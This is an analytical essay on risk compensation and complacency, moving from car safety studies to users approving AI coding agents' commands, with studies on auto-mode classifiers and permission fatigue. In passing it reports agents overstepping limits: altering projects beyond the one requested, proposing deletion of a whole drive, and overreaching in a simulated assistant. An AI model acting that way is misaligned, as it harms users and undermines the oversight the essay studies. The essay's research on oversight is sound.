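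Crash records cover far more people, but make it harder to tell why anything happened. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, analysed US crashes from 1995 to 2007 for the government's road safety agency. For vehicles with and without anti-lock brakes, they compared crashes that the brakes might affect with crashes that the brakes could not, such as being hit while stationary. Anti-lock brakes cut all crashes by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks and vans. But they made almost no difference to fatal crashes, with an estimated 1% fall for cars and a 1% rise for light trucks and vans.

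The fatal crashes had changed in kind. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals fell by 13% for cars, while fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%, and by 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads. If drivers were taking corners faster because they trusted their brakes, we might expect this pattern. But Kahane and Dang list several other explanations, such as the following:

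- Drivers may have pumped the pedal, as they had learned to do with older brakes, which stops the system from working properly.
- They may have lifted their foot when the pedal started to vibrate.
- In a panic, a driver may jerk the steering wheel while braking. With locked wheels the car would have gone straight on, but with anti-lock brakes it follows the wheel off the road.

The agency spent several years testing these ideas with interviews, a driving simulator and recordings of ordinary drivers. It found little evidence that people drove more aggressively with anti-lock brakes. In 2009, Kahane and Dang still could not explain the extra crashes.

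In the early 1990s, anti-lock brakes were associated with a 28% rise in fatal crashes off the road, but the figure later fell to a third of that. In between, carmakers, insurers and the government ran a campaign to teach drivers how to use the brakes. Kahane and Dang take the decline as a sign that many of the early crashes happened because people did not understand the system. That seems plausible, but the campaign told drivers to keep their foot down on the pedal and also not to follow other cars more closely or take curves faster than before. If it worked, we don't know whether it corrected poor technique or false confidence.

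A study by Harless and Hoffer supports poor technique as an explanation. From 1993 to 1995, drunk drivers of cars with anti-lock brakes were in 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers were in 11% fewer. It's hard to see why only drunk drivers would consciously trade safety for speed, although alcohol might make them overconfident as well as clumsy. However, a survey by TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found that older men and women had more accidents in cars with anti-lock brakes even when they knew about the system. TRL suggested that some of them may lack the strength to press the pedal hard enough.

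What happened to Summer Yue's inbox fits this second kind of failure better than it fits risk compensation. If OpenClaw would have obeyed a plain "stop", her longer orders were a mistake like pumping the pedal with anti-lock brakes. People can have accidents with a new safeguard because they don't know how to operate it, even if they are no more willing to take risks than before.

Better brakes can also shift risk to someone else without making anyone careless. Evans and Gerrish, whose study Vrolix describes, found that cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front on wet roads but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because they stop faster than the cars following them can. On dry roads, though, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23% more likely to run into a moving car ahead, which is harder to explain unless their drivers were going faster or following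 more closely.

### Airbags and road lights

The evidence on whether airbags change driving is mixed, although they give drivers so little feedback that they should hardly have an effect. Hoffer and Millner looked at 21 car models that gained a driver's airbag, and found that injury insurance claims rose relative to other cars for 16 of them, and claims for damage to the car rose for 18. With more data, Peterson and colleagues found that claims increased in two of the four periods they studied. Both studies compared insurance claims by car model and did not observe anyone's driving. Manufacturers often change other things when they add an airbag, and a new model may attract different buyers. The researchers tried to adjust for redesigns, but they did not know who was driving.

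Road lighting is a much clearer case. In a Norwegian study that Vrolix summarises, Assum and colleagues recorded the speed of 273,780 vehicles before and after a road got lights, using daylight hours and a neighbouring unlit stretch for comparison. Drivers went faster with the lights on, both on straight sections and in curves, and said they paid somewhat less attention. Despite this compensation, a review by Elvik found that installing lights on dark roads reduces fatal accidents at night by 64% on average, and injury accidents by 28%.

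People also differ in how much they compensate. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, an analysis of a year of Israeli police records, finds that cars with certain safety systems got more speeding tickets, but only if they also had parking tickets. People who already break rules may use the extra safety to break more of them. Or people who drive a lot may collect more tickets of every kind and also be more willing to pay for safety systems.

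### Helmets and racing cars

A cycle helmet is a highly visible safeguard, but it does nothing until the rider falls. In 2016, Gamble and Walker asked 80 adults to play a computer game in which they inflated a balloon for points and lost them if it burst. Half wore a cycle helmet and half a baseball cap, supposedly to hold an eye tracker. The people in helmets took more risks.

Radun and colleagues objected in 2018 that the balloon experiment did not show risk compensation, because a helmet can't protect anyone from a balloon bursting on a screen. They have a point, since someone who compensates takes more of the risk that the safeguard reduces, and the participants wearing helmets took more of an unrelated risk. If the result is real, it suggests that wearing safety equipment can make people bolder in general. But we can learn little from the experiment about how people ride.

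A 2019 review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues found 23 studies of actual riding. Eighteen didn't support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same research group, supported it. In many of the studies, people with helmets rode more safely than people without. Careful people are more likely to buy a helmet, so this doesn't show that helmets make people careful. That difference in who wears helmets also makes the count of 18 to two less decisive than it looks, because the wearers' caution could hide a small increase in risk-taking.

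A 2011 field experiment by Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg avoids this problem. They had 35 cyclists ride 400 metres downhill twice, once with a helmet and once without. People who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without one, while people who didn't rode at the same speed either way. Streff had found the reverse, since his drivers sped up after gaining a belt but did not slow down after losing one. Both samples were small, so either pattern could be partly chance. But if the cycling result holds, people given a new safeguard may behave much as before at first, then take more risks as they come to rely on it. An experiment that gives people a sandbox for one afternoon could miss that change.

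Racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to compensate, because driving faster and closer to other cars helps them win. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied the American stock car series NASCAR, where they could follow individual drivers and races instead of relying on national totals. They found strong evidence that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Pope and Tollison (2010) found the same after NASCAR required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. These are some of the clearest results supporting Peltzman's theory, but they come from people who compete for prize money on a closed track and accept frequent crashes as part of the job.

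### Which of these cases resemble an AI agent

The table puts the main cases in rough order of how much of the safeguard's expected benefit went missing.

| Safeguard | How people notice it | Share of benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | The car stays under control in hard braking | About all, for accidents |
| Anti-lock brakes in US cars | The same, but most drivers rarely brake that hard | About all for fatal crashes, less for others, and the cause is unclear |
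| Road lights | They can see further all the time | Some |
| Seat belts under US laws | They buckle it, then mostly forget it | Probably less than a fifth through deaths outside the car |
| Cycle helmets | They wear it but rarely test it | None in most studies |

Hedlund's conditions explain some of this order. All of these safeguards affect their users, who are free to change how they drive or ride. The cases differ more in whether people notice the protection while taking the risk, and in how much they gain by taking more risk. A Munich taxi driver could feel the better brakes and earn money from them. Most people can hardly feel a seat belt, and gain little by driving more dangerously with one on.

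The order of the rows is imperfect evidence for the conditions, because the studies also used different methods. The Munich row comes from a trial in one taxi fleet, the seat belt row from deaths across whole states, and the helmet row from a count of studies for and against. Road lights are a useful check because the Norwegian researchers observed faster driving directly, and the accident figures show that the extra speed cancelled only part of the lights' benefit.

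By these standards, a backup is more like a helmet, while an agent that no longer asks for approval is more like the taxi than the seat belt. The agent's user notices at once that the prompts have stopped, and saves time on every task by letting the agent do more. Auto mode and a sandbox that runs commands without asking both fit this description, so if the comparison holds, we should expect a fair amount of compensation for both.

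The analogy with driving is weaker in other ways. A driver who takes a bend too fast feels the car slide, and the fright is a warning. Someone using an agent may get no warning from a near miss, such as a command that would have deleted the wrong folder if that folder had existed. Most users also have less reason to be careful, because they risk losing some work, while a driver risks death.

The biggest difference between seat belts and automated review of an agent's actions is that the review can replace the user's own checking. Drivers still have to watch the road and steer, however safe they feel, and if they stop looking they will crash within seconds. Users can stop checking an agent's actions without any obvious consequence. Suppose a careful user reads every request and catches 95% of the harmful ones, so 5% get through. The user then switches to a classifier that misses 17%, as the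 early version of auto mode did with overeager actions, and stops reading. More than three times as many harmful requests now get through, even though the user has not given the agent any extra tasks. If the user had kept reading as well, and the two checks' misses were independent, less than 1% would have got through.

Researchers who measured only how much people delegate to AI agents, as road researchers measure speed, would miss any decline in how closely people check the agents' work. They would need to measure checking too.

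## Why people stop checking systems that are usually right

People may check an agent less because they feel protected, or because checking almost never turns up a problem. Researchers call it automation complacency when someone checks an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Users of AI agents are prone to a related problem, approval fatigue, in which they pay less attention to permission requests as the requests multiply. Neither problem requires faith in safeguards or knowledge of AI. But a tired user who approves a dangerous command looks just like one who trusted a safeguard too much, and if that user works in AI, people can easily blame their expertise.

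### How good performance wears down attention

Suppose a harmful action would make a user lose eight hours of work, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and careful reading catches 90% of the harmful ones. Reading a request then saves about 26 seconds on average (0.001 × 0.9 × 8 hours), so it is worth doing if it takes ten seconds. If a better agent makes only one harmful request in 10,000, reading saves less than three seconds, and a sensible user would mostly stop. So people who read less as agents improve aren't necessarily complacent, though they are if they stop while one request in 1,000 is still harmful.

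A clean record barely helps users tell these two agents apart. Someone who reads 200 requests has an 82% chance of finding nothing harmful with the worse agent and a 98% chance with the better one. Once users stop reading, their record can stay clean even if the agent gets worse.

Competing tasks make people check even less. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do a simplified version of a pilot's work. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they were supposed to step in when it missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, those whose system was equally reliable throughout noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring the gauges was their only job, people did it well however reliable the system was.

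In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this and later research and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found it in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation when it is wrong. Training and instructions did not prevent that bias. A permission request is close to a recommendation, since the agent has already chosen the action and only needs the person's approval.

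The review found complacency in both experts and beginners, so a specialist who approves something dangerous may have made the same mistake as anyone else. This weakens the common argument that knowing a lot made the specialist careless. The review doesn't show that experts are worse than beginners. It also doesn't show that they are exactly as bad, since one group could still be more complacent than the other.

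Someone using an agent nearly always has a competing task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users are trying to get their own work done while also judging whether each step is correct, safe and likely to have side effects. Approving steps also becomes a habit with repetition. When approval has been the right answer 200 times in a row, people can approve the next step before they have read it.

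Over time, users may also lose the ability to check. Mitchell and colleagues apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled to fix even simple problems. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and much of the evidence concerns chatbots or older kinds of automation. But if the argument is right, a user who decides to start reading carefully again after six months may no longer understand the project well enough to do it.

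### Drivers who are supposed to watch the road

Cars with partial automation steer within their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Driving one resembles supervising an AI agent much more than driving with a seat belt or anti-lock brakes does, because the driver's main job is to check what the system is doing.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, has studied such drivers with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, for four weeks. Cameras recorded how often they used a phone, ate, groomed themselves or did anything else that took their eyes and hands from driving. The researchers split the drivers into three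 groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the study. The table shows the share of motorway driving time that drivers spent on these distractions.

| Group | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
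| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B behaved much as the theory of complacency predicts. At first they were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, presumably because they were monitoring an unfamiliar system. Two weeks later, they were distracted while using it more than three times as often as before.

However, these two groups used Pilot Assist for a total of only about 1.6 hours in the last two weeks, so a few trips could have produced much of the change. The overall rise in group A was not statistically significant. An earlier IIHS article, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, reported that drivers were more than twice as likely to seem disengaged after a month, but it was about the drivers in group A, so it isn't separate evidence.

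Group C used Pilot Assist for 26 hours and was distracted about a third of the time from the start, which gradual complacency can't easily explain. A change in training may be the reason. The researchers' briefing for groups A and B stressed what the system could not do, while group C heard mainly about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. If the briefing caused the difference, group C's behaviour looks more like risk compensation, since the drivers relaxed because of their beliefs about the system rather than long experience with it. But group C also had newer software and did more motorway driving, and the study can't separate these possible causes.

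Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, found less cause for alarm. They had people commute in partially automated cars for six to eight weeks and told them to leave the automation off one day a week. This addresses a problem in most such studies, where people tend to switch automation on when the road is easy and they might pick up their phones anyway. Listening to the radio was the only secondary activity that increased compared with the days without automation. Drivers showed no significant increase in fatigue, and they took over more often in demanding conditions.

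Even so, the cars had to warn these drivers more often as the weeks went by, which Cooper and colleagues interpret as more relaxed use of the system. The AAA Foundation's account of what is evidently the same project adds that drivers became more likely to do other things as they got used to the system. The two studies suggest that people relax with practice, but it's unclear how much more distracted they become than they would have been on the same road without automation.

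Drivers can also learn to satisfy a check without paying attention. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. The car detected attention only through small forces on the steering wheel, and reminded drivers to nudge the wheel if it detected none. Between the first week and the fourth, these reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, but the louder warnings that followed an ignored reminder became 64% less frequent because drivers had learned to respond in time. They also looked away from the road more in the seconds around each reminder than they had at first. Someone who clicks "approve" the moment a request appears may similarly have learned to make the interruption go away.

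If reliability makes people complacent, they should stay more alert when a system occasionally shows its limits. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested this in a simulator with 45 people, who each drove a city commute five times over about ten days. For 22 people, the automation worked perfectly. For the other 23, it signaled five times per drive that it had reached a limit and gave them four seconds to take over. Near the end of the last drive, the automation failed without warning for everyone, and the car headed for a construction barrier while the display still showed the automation as active.

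The drivers who had experienced the system's limits reacted faster. Four of them came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, compared with eight of those who had only seen it work. One driver from the first group and two from the second hit the barrier. Both groups had looked away from the road about 20% of the time, and this hardly changed from drive to drive, probably because a gaze monitor warned them whenever they looked away for too long. The monitor did not ensure that they would react.

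The evidence that the announced limits caused the difference is weaker. Nkusi and colleagues ran the two groups as separate studies several months apart instead of assigning people at random, and the group that would encounter the limits trusted the system less even before its first drive. Still, the result agrees with the 1993 experiment, in which people watched a system more closely if it went through unreliable periods. So an AI agent that almost never does anything alarming may be the hardest kind to supervise.

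### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most of its subscribers, it tested how many dangerous requests people miss when they supervise an agent, which driving studies can't measure. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the request did no harm.

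The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change.

Claude Code's ordinary users reject about 3% of all permission requests, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. If the testers rejected harmless requests about as often, then their 5% rejection rate for dangerous commands after 50 requests means they could hardly tell the two apart.

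We can work out how much the testers would have added to auto mode from Anthropic's figures on how often the two checks disagreed. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Someone who reads every request carefully would add much more than these testers did, but we shouldn't assume that people and classifiers miss different things.

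There are several reasons not to take 13.6% as the rate for ordinary users:

- Anthropic sells the feature that did better, and published the result to justify making it the default.
- The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if the agent deleted something. They may well have assumed that the study's organisers would not let anything bad happen.
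- A reviewer can catch everything by rejecting everything. To compare people with auto mode fairly, we would also need to know how many safe commands each of them rejected in the study.

The decline over a session is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command or how many testers saw it late. Testers who saw it after more than 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the beginning. If so, some of the fall from 17% to 5% would reflect differences between testers rather than each tester becoming less attentive.

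Even with these problems, the result is hard to dismiss. Real users have more to lose than the testers did, but they see dangerous requests much less often than once per session, and no evaluator is watching them. If ordinary users did three times as well as the testers, they would still miss most dangerous commands.

### What people do with real requests

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but the approval rate is weak evidence of that unless we know how many requests they should have rejected. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, someone who read every request and rejected only the harmful ones would approve 99.9%. The planted commands are better evidence because every tester should have rejected them.

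Despite the 97% figure, users are evidently willing to read something and say no to it. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before starting a larger task, and users reject 39% of these plans. This could be because plans are far less frequent than commands, are written in plain language, and describe work that users have opinions about how to do. Plans also frequently need changing, so reading them is often useful. This fits the idea that people pay attention where they expect to find something, though users may reject a plan because they thought of an improvement, not because they spotted a danger.

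IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers whose systems let them share the steering are more willing to take an active role in tricky situations than drivers whose systems switch off when they try. This may be a reason to ask people to approve plans rather than individual commands, since reviewing a plan is a bit like sharing the steering, while approving the 60th command is more like nudging the wheel to silence a reminder. But the systems may not have caused the difference, because drivers may have chosen cars that suited their habits. A good plan also doesn't guarantee good actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, so people who have read a plan carefully may feel excused from reading the commands.

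Many users turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass permissions mode, a form of auto-approve. By June 2026, 62% of users had either used this mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (text commands that control a computer). About half of those who use Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule to allow certain shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

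Fatigue probably accounts for some of this. Gusto, a payroll company and Anthropic customer, says it adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks entirely. But the counts of sessions in bypass mode combine tired users with people working in a sandbox, where permission requests would add little, and people who never had the patience for them.

### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

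*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or denied an AI agent's commands against the clock. Players caught about 66% of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers, and 88% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the computer.

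The main reason for caution is that about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, as Wauters acknowledges. Suppose a command looks slightly odd in a way that is twice as common among threats as among safe commands. In the game, it would have about a 51% chance of being a threat, so blocking it would be sensible. If only one command in 1,000 were a threat, that chance would be 0.2%, and approving the command would usually be sensible. Players also knew they were looking for threats and got another one to find every few seconds, so their attention had no time to lapse from lack of reward.

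Threats were so frequent that players blocked many safe commands. They blocked 45% of the agent's attempts to delete old build files, a routine step, and 59% of its attempts to download software packages from a company's internal server. Only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Even blocking a fifth would be intolerable in real work. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a user who did so would stop the agent about 200 times for each real threat. Anyone in that position would soon become less suspicious and so miss more threats.

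The two studies suggest that people can recognise many dangerous commands when they are looking for them but often miss them otherwise. The comparison is rough because the commands were different, and the players were volunteers trying to get a high score, while the testers had other work to do. But players missed 12% of the most blatant threats, while testers missed 86% of commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. Differences in how often threats appeared and whether people were warned about them probably contributed to so large a gap.

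The game is weaker evidence of fatigue. Players got better over the first few commands and worse towards the end, but each play averaged only about ten decisions, and Wauters suggests that players may have rushed as time ran out.

Players also missed some threats because they did not understand them. They missed "npm run analyze" most often, 65% of the time. This command runs the script that the project has stored under the name "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The script's text appeared in the history just above the request. Players missed the three threats hidden behind familiar script names 52% of the time, compared with 28% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. Someone could read such a request carefully and still approve it because they had not checked what the script did.

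### Telling fatigue apart from risk compensation

A user may check too little because they are tired or because they feel protected, and the two causes lead to different predictions. Fatigue depends on how many requests a person has already seen, so they should catch a smaller share of dangerous requests by the 50th request than at the start, even if their beliefs about their protection stay the same. Under risk compensation, people take less care because they believe they are protected, so someone who thinks a classifier will catch whatever they miss should read less carefully from the first request.

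Fatigue and a feeling of being protected can lead to opposite predictions. In auto mode, Claude Code seldom asks for approval, but it starts asking again if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Because users have seen few requests by then, we would expect those who suffer only from fatigue to read these more carefully than they would in Manual mode. We would expect users who feel protected by the classifier to read them less carefully, unless they realise that it has just been finding problems.

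The causes also call for different remedies. A tired user needs fewer requests, or requests that are more often worth reading. Telling them how often the classifier fails would not make the 60th command less tedious to review. A user who trusts the classifier too much does need to know how often it fails, and might delegate just as much if the only change were fewer interruptions.

Complacency about the agent itself is harder to separate from risk compensation, because it can also involve a belief. After a month without trouble, a user may think that the agent rarely errs, that the safeguards catch its errors, or both. Either belief makes unreviewed actions seem safer, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which belief changed. The driving studies all have this problem, since a driver who relaxes with Pilot Assist may be trusting its steering or expecting it to brake in an emergency.

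Fatigue can still lead to reckless delegation when users overestimate their own attention. Suppose someone gives an agent wide access because they plan to read every request and expect to catch 95% of the harmful ones. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 17 times as many harmful requests get through as they expected. They have relied too heavily on their own review as a safeguard. If they had known the true figure, they might have kept the agent in a sandbox or used a classifier to check its requests.

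Fatigue could also make expertise look dangerous. People who work in AI probably use agents more than most, so they see more requests and have more time to form a habit of approving them. If they approved requests more carelessly than occasional users, the number of requests might fully explain the difference, so any comparison of experienced and new users has to account for it.

But fatigue cannot be the main reason for the testers' poor results. They missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, before they had much chance to tire, and about 95% after 50 requests. So the increase accounts for only 12 points of the final miss rate. The rest could come from failing to recognise the danger, from having nothing at stake, or from habits that testers brought from their own work. It could also come from risk compensation, if testers felt safe because they were in a test environment,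 but Anthropic's experiment did not measure what they believed.

Fatigue also doesn't explain choices that people make only once. Summer Yue's weeks of success with the toy inbox may have made her complacent, but connecting the real one was a single decision, not one in a long series of approvals. Choosing a sandbox, handing over a password and starting the day in bypass mode are similar. Past annoyance with approval requests may influence these choices, but someone who turns off approvals the first time they use an agent has not yet received any requests.

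## Whether people grant AI agents more when they feel protected

Fatigue and habit can make people careless even if they have no faith in safeguards, so researchers testing the first claim need to find out whether people delegate more because they feel protected. Some researchers looked for this effect among computer users long before AI agents existed, mainly by studying antivirus software.

### Antivirus software and an unknown program

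Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It's All About The Benjamins*, paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to download a program and run it for an hour. Participants had no way to know that the program was harmless. The instructions did not explain what it did. They mentioned a research project at Carnegie Mellon University, but nothing on the university's websites confirmed that the project existed. The payment rose each week, from one cent to a dollar. Of the people who viewed the job, 22% ran the program for one cent and 43% for a dollar.

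The program recorded which other programs were running on the same computer. Of the 965 people who ran it, 766 appeared to have security software, and 17.6% of those also had malware, compared with 11.6% of the other 199. Christin and colleagues, citing Peltzman's theory, suggest that people may take more risks when they have security software because they trust it blindly.

This difference is weak evidence. Christin and colleagues identified programs only by name and counted anything that looked like security software, so they think it likely that some of it was malware in disguise. About 135 machines seemed to have both malware and security software. If just 12 of them had only a fake antivirus program, the infection rates would be 16.3% with real security software and 16.6% without it. Some people may also have installed antivirus software because they already had a virus.

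More importantly, the researchers only learned what was on a computer if its owner ran the program. They therefore couldn't test risk compensation directly by checking whether people with security software were more willing to run the program.

Comments on Mechanical Turk forums are more revealing, though anecdotal. People vouched for the job partly because their antivirus software had not flagged it. Such software mostly recognises malware that is already on a list, so the lack of an alert is very weak evidence that a brand-new program is safe. These people seem to have overrated a safeguard and used it to justify a risk. But false confidence can't explain everything, because about 70% of the people who answered a follow-up survey understood that running unknown programs was dangerous, and all of them had done it. For half of the downloads, the program also requested administrator access,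 which made newer versions of Windows display a warning, but the warning had no measurable effect.

Jardine (2020), in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, surveyed 1,072 people and found that those with commercial antivirus software were more likely to report a security incident in the past year. This could be because people buy the software after an incident, or because it alerts them to incidents that others miss, but a difference remained after Jardine tried to correct for both. The difference shrank by about seven percentage points with each year of use, as we would expect if new users trust the software too much and then learn its limits. But it could also have shrunk because people who had a bad experience stopped using the software, leaving luckier or more careful users in the long-term group.

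Researchers disagree about whether people take more risks when they feel protected. According to *Risk homeostasis in information security*, some think they do but that the effect is hard to predict, while others reject the idea entirely. The question may be hard to settle partly because people can respond to protection in several ways. Ben-Asher and Meyer, in *The Triad of Risk-Related Behaviors (TriRB)*, distinguish how much risk people expose themselves to, whether they use security features, and how they respond to warnings. For someone with an AI agent, these correspond to what work to hand over, whether to use a sandbox or auto mode, and how carefully to answer permission requests. Someone could keep reading every request carefully while giving the agent far more dangerous work.

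Even when people respond to protection, they may not respond well. In *User detection of threats with different security measures*, Yaakov, Meyer and colleagues (2020) let participants choose their own security settings and found that they did not adjust their behaviour optimally to those settings.

### What users say about sandboxes and safeguards

People who use agents at work say they grant more permissions when they have protection. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then surveyed others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% said they were more likely to do so when safeguards constrained risky actions. Three of the 18 interviewees said they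 pay less attention to requests when the agent is in a controlled environment.

This may be sensible, because isolation limits the damage an agent can do. The other answers also suggest that people respond to real differences in risk. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more comfortable granting read-only permission, 81.3% were more likely to agree if the access had clear bounds, and 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files. The gap between 82.2% and 55.1% makes some sense too, because a safeguard that relies on recognising risky actions can miss some. But the survey only counted how many people chose each answer, so we don't know how much more any of them would grant.

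We also can't tell from these answers whether people grant too much. Suppose two developers both say they are more relaxed in an isolated environment. One turns off approvals in a container with no passwords or network access. The other turns them off in a sandbox from which the agent can still reach the company's database, because one of the project's files contains the password. Probably only the second is reckless. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what each developer thinks the agent can reach, what it can actually reach, and what the developer would allow if they knew.

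One of the three interviewees who relax in controlled environments once gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The boundary around the workspace did not protect the projects inside it. Another interviewee remained cautious about deletion even in a confined environment, where the agent once asked to delete the computer's entire C drive.

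Self-reports are also only accurate if people know how they behave. In the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented.

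Newcomers to agents express similar preferences. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete everyday tasks with OpenClaw, using invented documents and a test email account. On a five-point agreement scale, the students averaged 4.00 for being comfortable only in a sandbox or other low-risk setting, and 4.45 for being willing to use such an agent in future with the right safeguards. How strongly they wanted to require approval depended on the task, averaging 4.65 for sending an email to a professor and 2.40 for checking which version of an assignment to submit. A mistake with the assignment could lower a student's grade, but students could check the agent's answer before submitting, whereas they could not recall a sent email.

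These students seem to be holding back for good reasons, and we should expect careful people like them to compensate most, by granting agents more when they feel protected. The danger is that they might accept something that only looks like the right safeguard. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), some users even took security warnings as a sign that a system was trustworthy.

### People who wrote their own rules

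Yan's experiment is more informative because it recorded what people approved. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day. The assistant sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished organising their trip. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 11 were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport, reading bank transactions, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly that the user was travelling, and reading private messages.

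Yan compared three ways of handling permissions. One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action themselves. For another 44, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The remaining 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. During the day, they saw a request only if their rule for that kind of action was "ask".

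One might expect people to be best protected by rules they wrote themselves. But these participants let through the most overreach.

| Overreach actions | Approved everything by hand | Had automated review | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 238 | 308 | 245 |
| Shown to the participant | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| Approved when shown | 96 (40.3%) | 142 (46.1%) | 133 (66.8%) |
| Ran automatically under "allow" | – | – | 15 |
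| Blocked automatically under "never" | – | – | 31 |
| Ran in the end | 96 (40.3%) | 142 (46.1%) | 148 (60.4%) |

The 66.8% approval rate is not directly comparable with the other two. If someone chose "never" for private information, the assistant did not ask them about their bank transactions or messages. They would probably have denied those requests, so we would expect the approval rate to be higher without them.

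The last row avoids this problem because it counts all seven overreach actions for every participant, whether or not a rule settled them in advance. People who wrote rules still let 60.4% of the overreach actions run, about 20 percentage points more than people who approved everything by hand (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). The gap between people who wrote rules and people with automated review was about 15 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

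Yan also recruited extra people only for the rule-writing group, to make the groups more equal in size, so assignment was not fully random. Among the 94 people who took part before that, the gap between those who wrote rules and those who approved by hand was 25 points. Only 16 of them wrote rules, so the estimate is imprecise, but the extra recruits didn't create the effect.

"Allow" rules explain little of the result, because people personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. They were asked about these actions because they had mostly chosen "ask". They chose it even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no necessary ones.

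### Did the rules make people feel protected?

People who write their own rules may feel that they have dealt with the danger and can relax. If so, they approved more because of a safeguard that gave them little real protection, which would support the first claim. Yan didn't ask participants whether they felt protected, but they did rate how much they felt in control. These ratings were high in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them. This counts somewhat against the idea that writing rules made people feel especially safe, although someone can feel in control without believing that anything will catch their mistakes.

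The wording of the rules may also have made people more willing to approve. Someone who has just chosen "ask me first" over "never" has implied that they might agree. When the request arrives, they have been asked, as they wanted, so they may treat the question as a formality. Yan draws a similar distinction between expressing a preference and committing to a decision.

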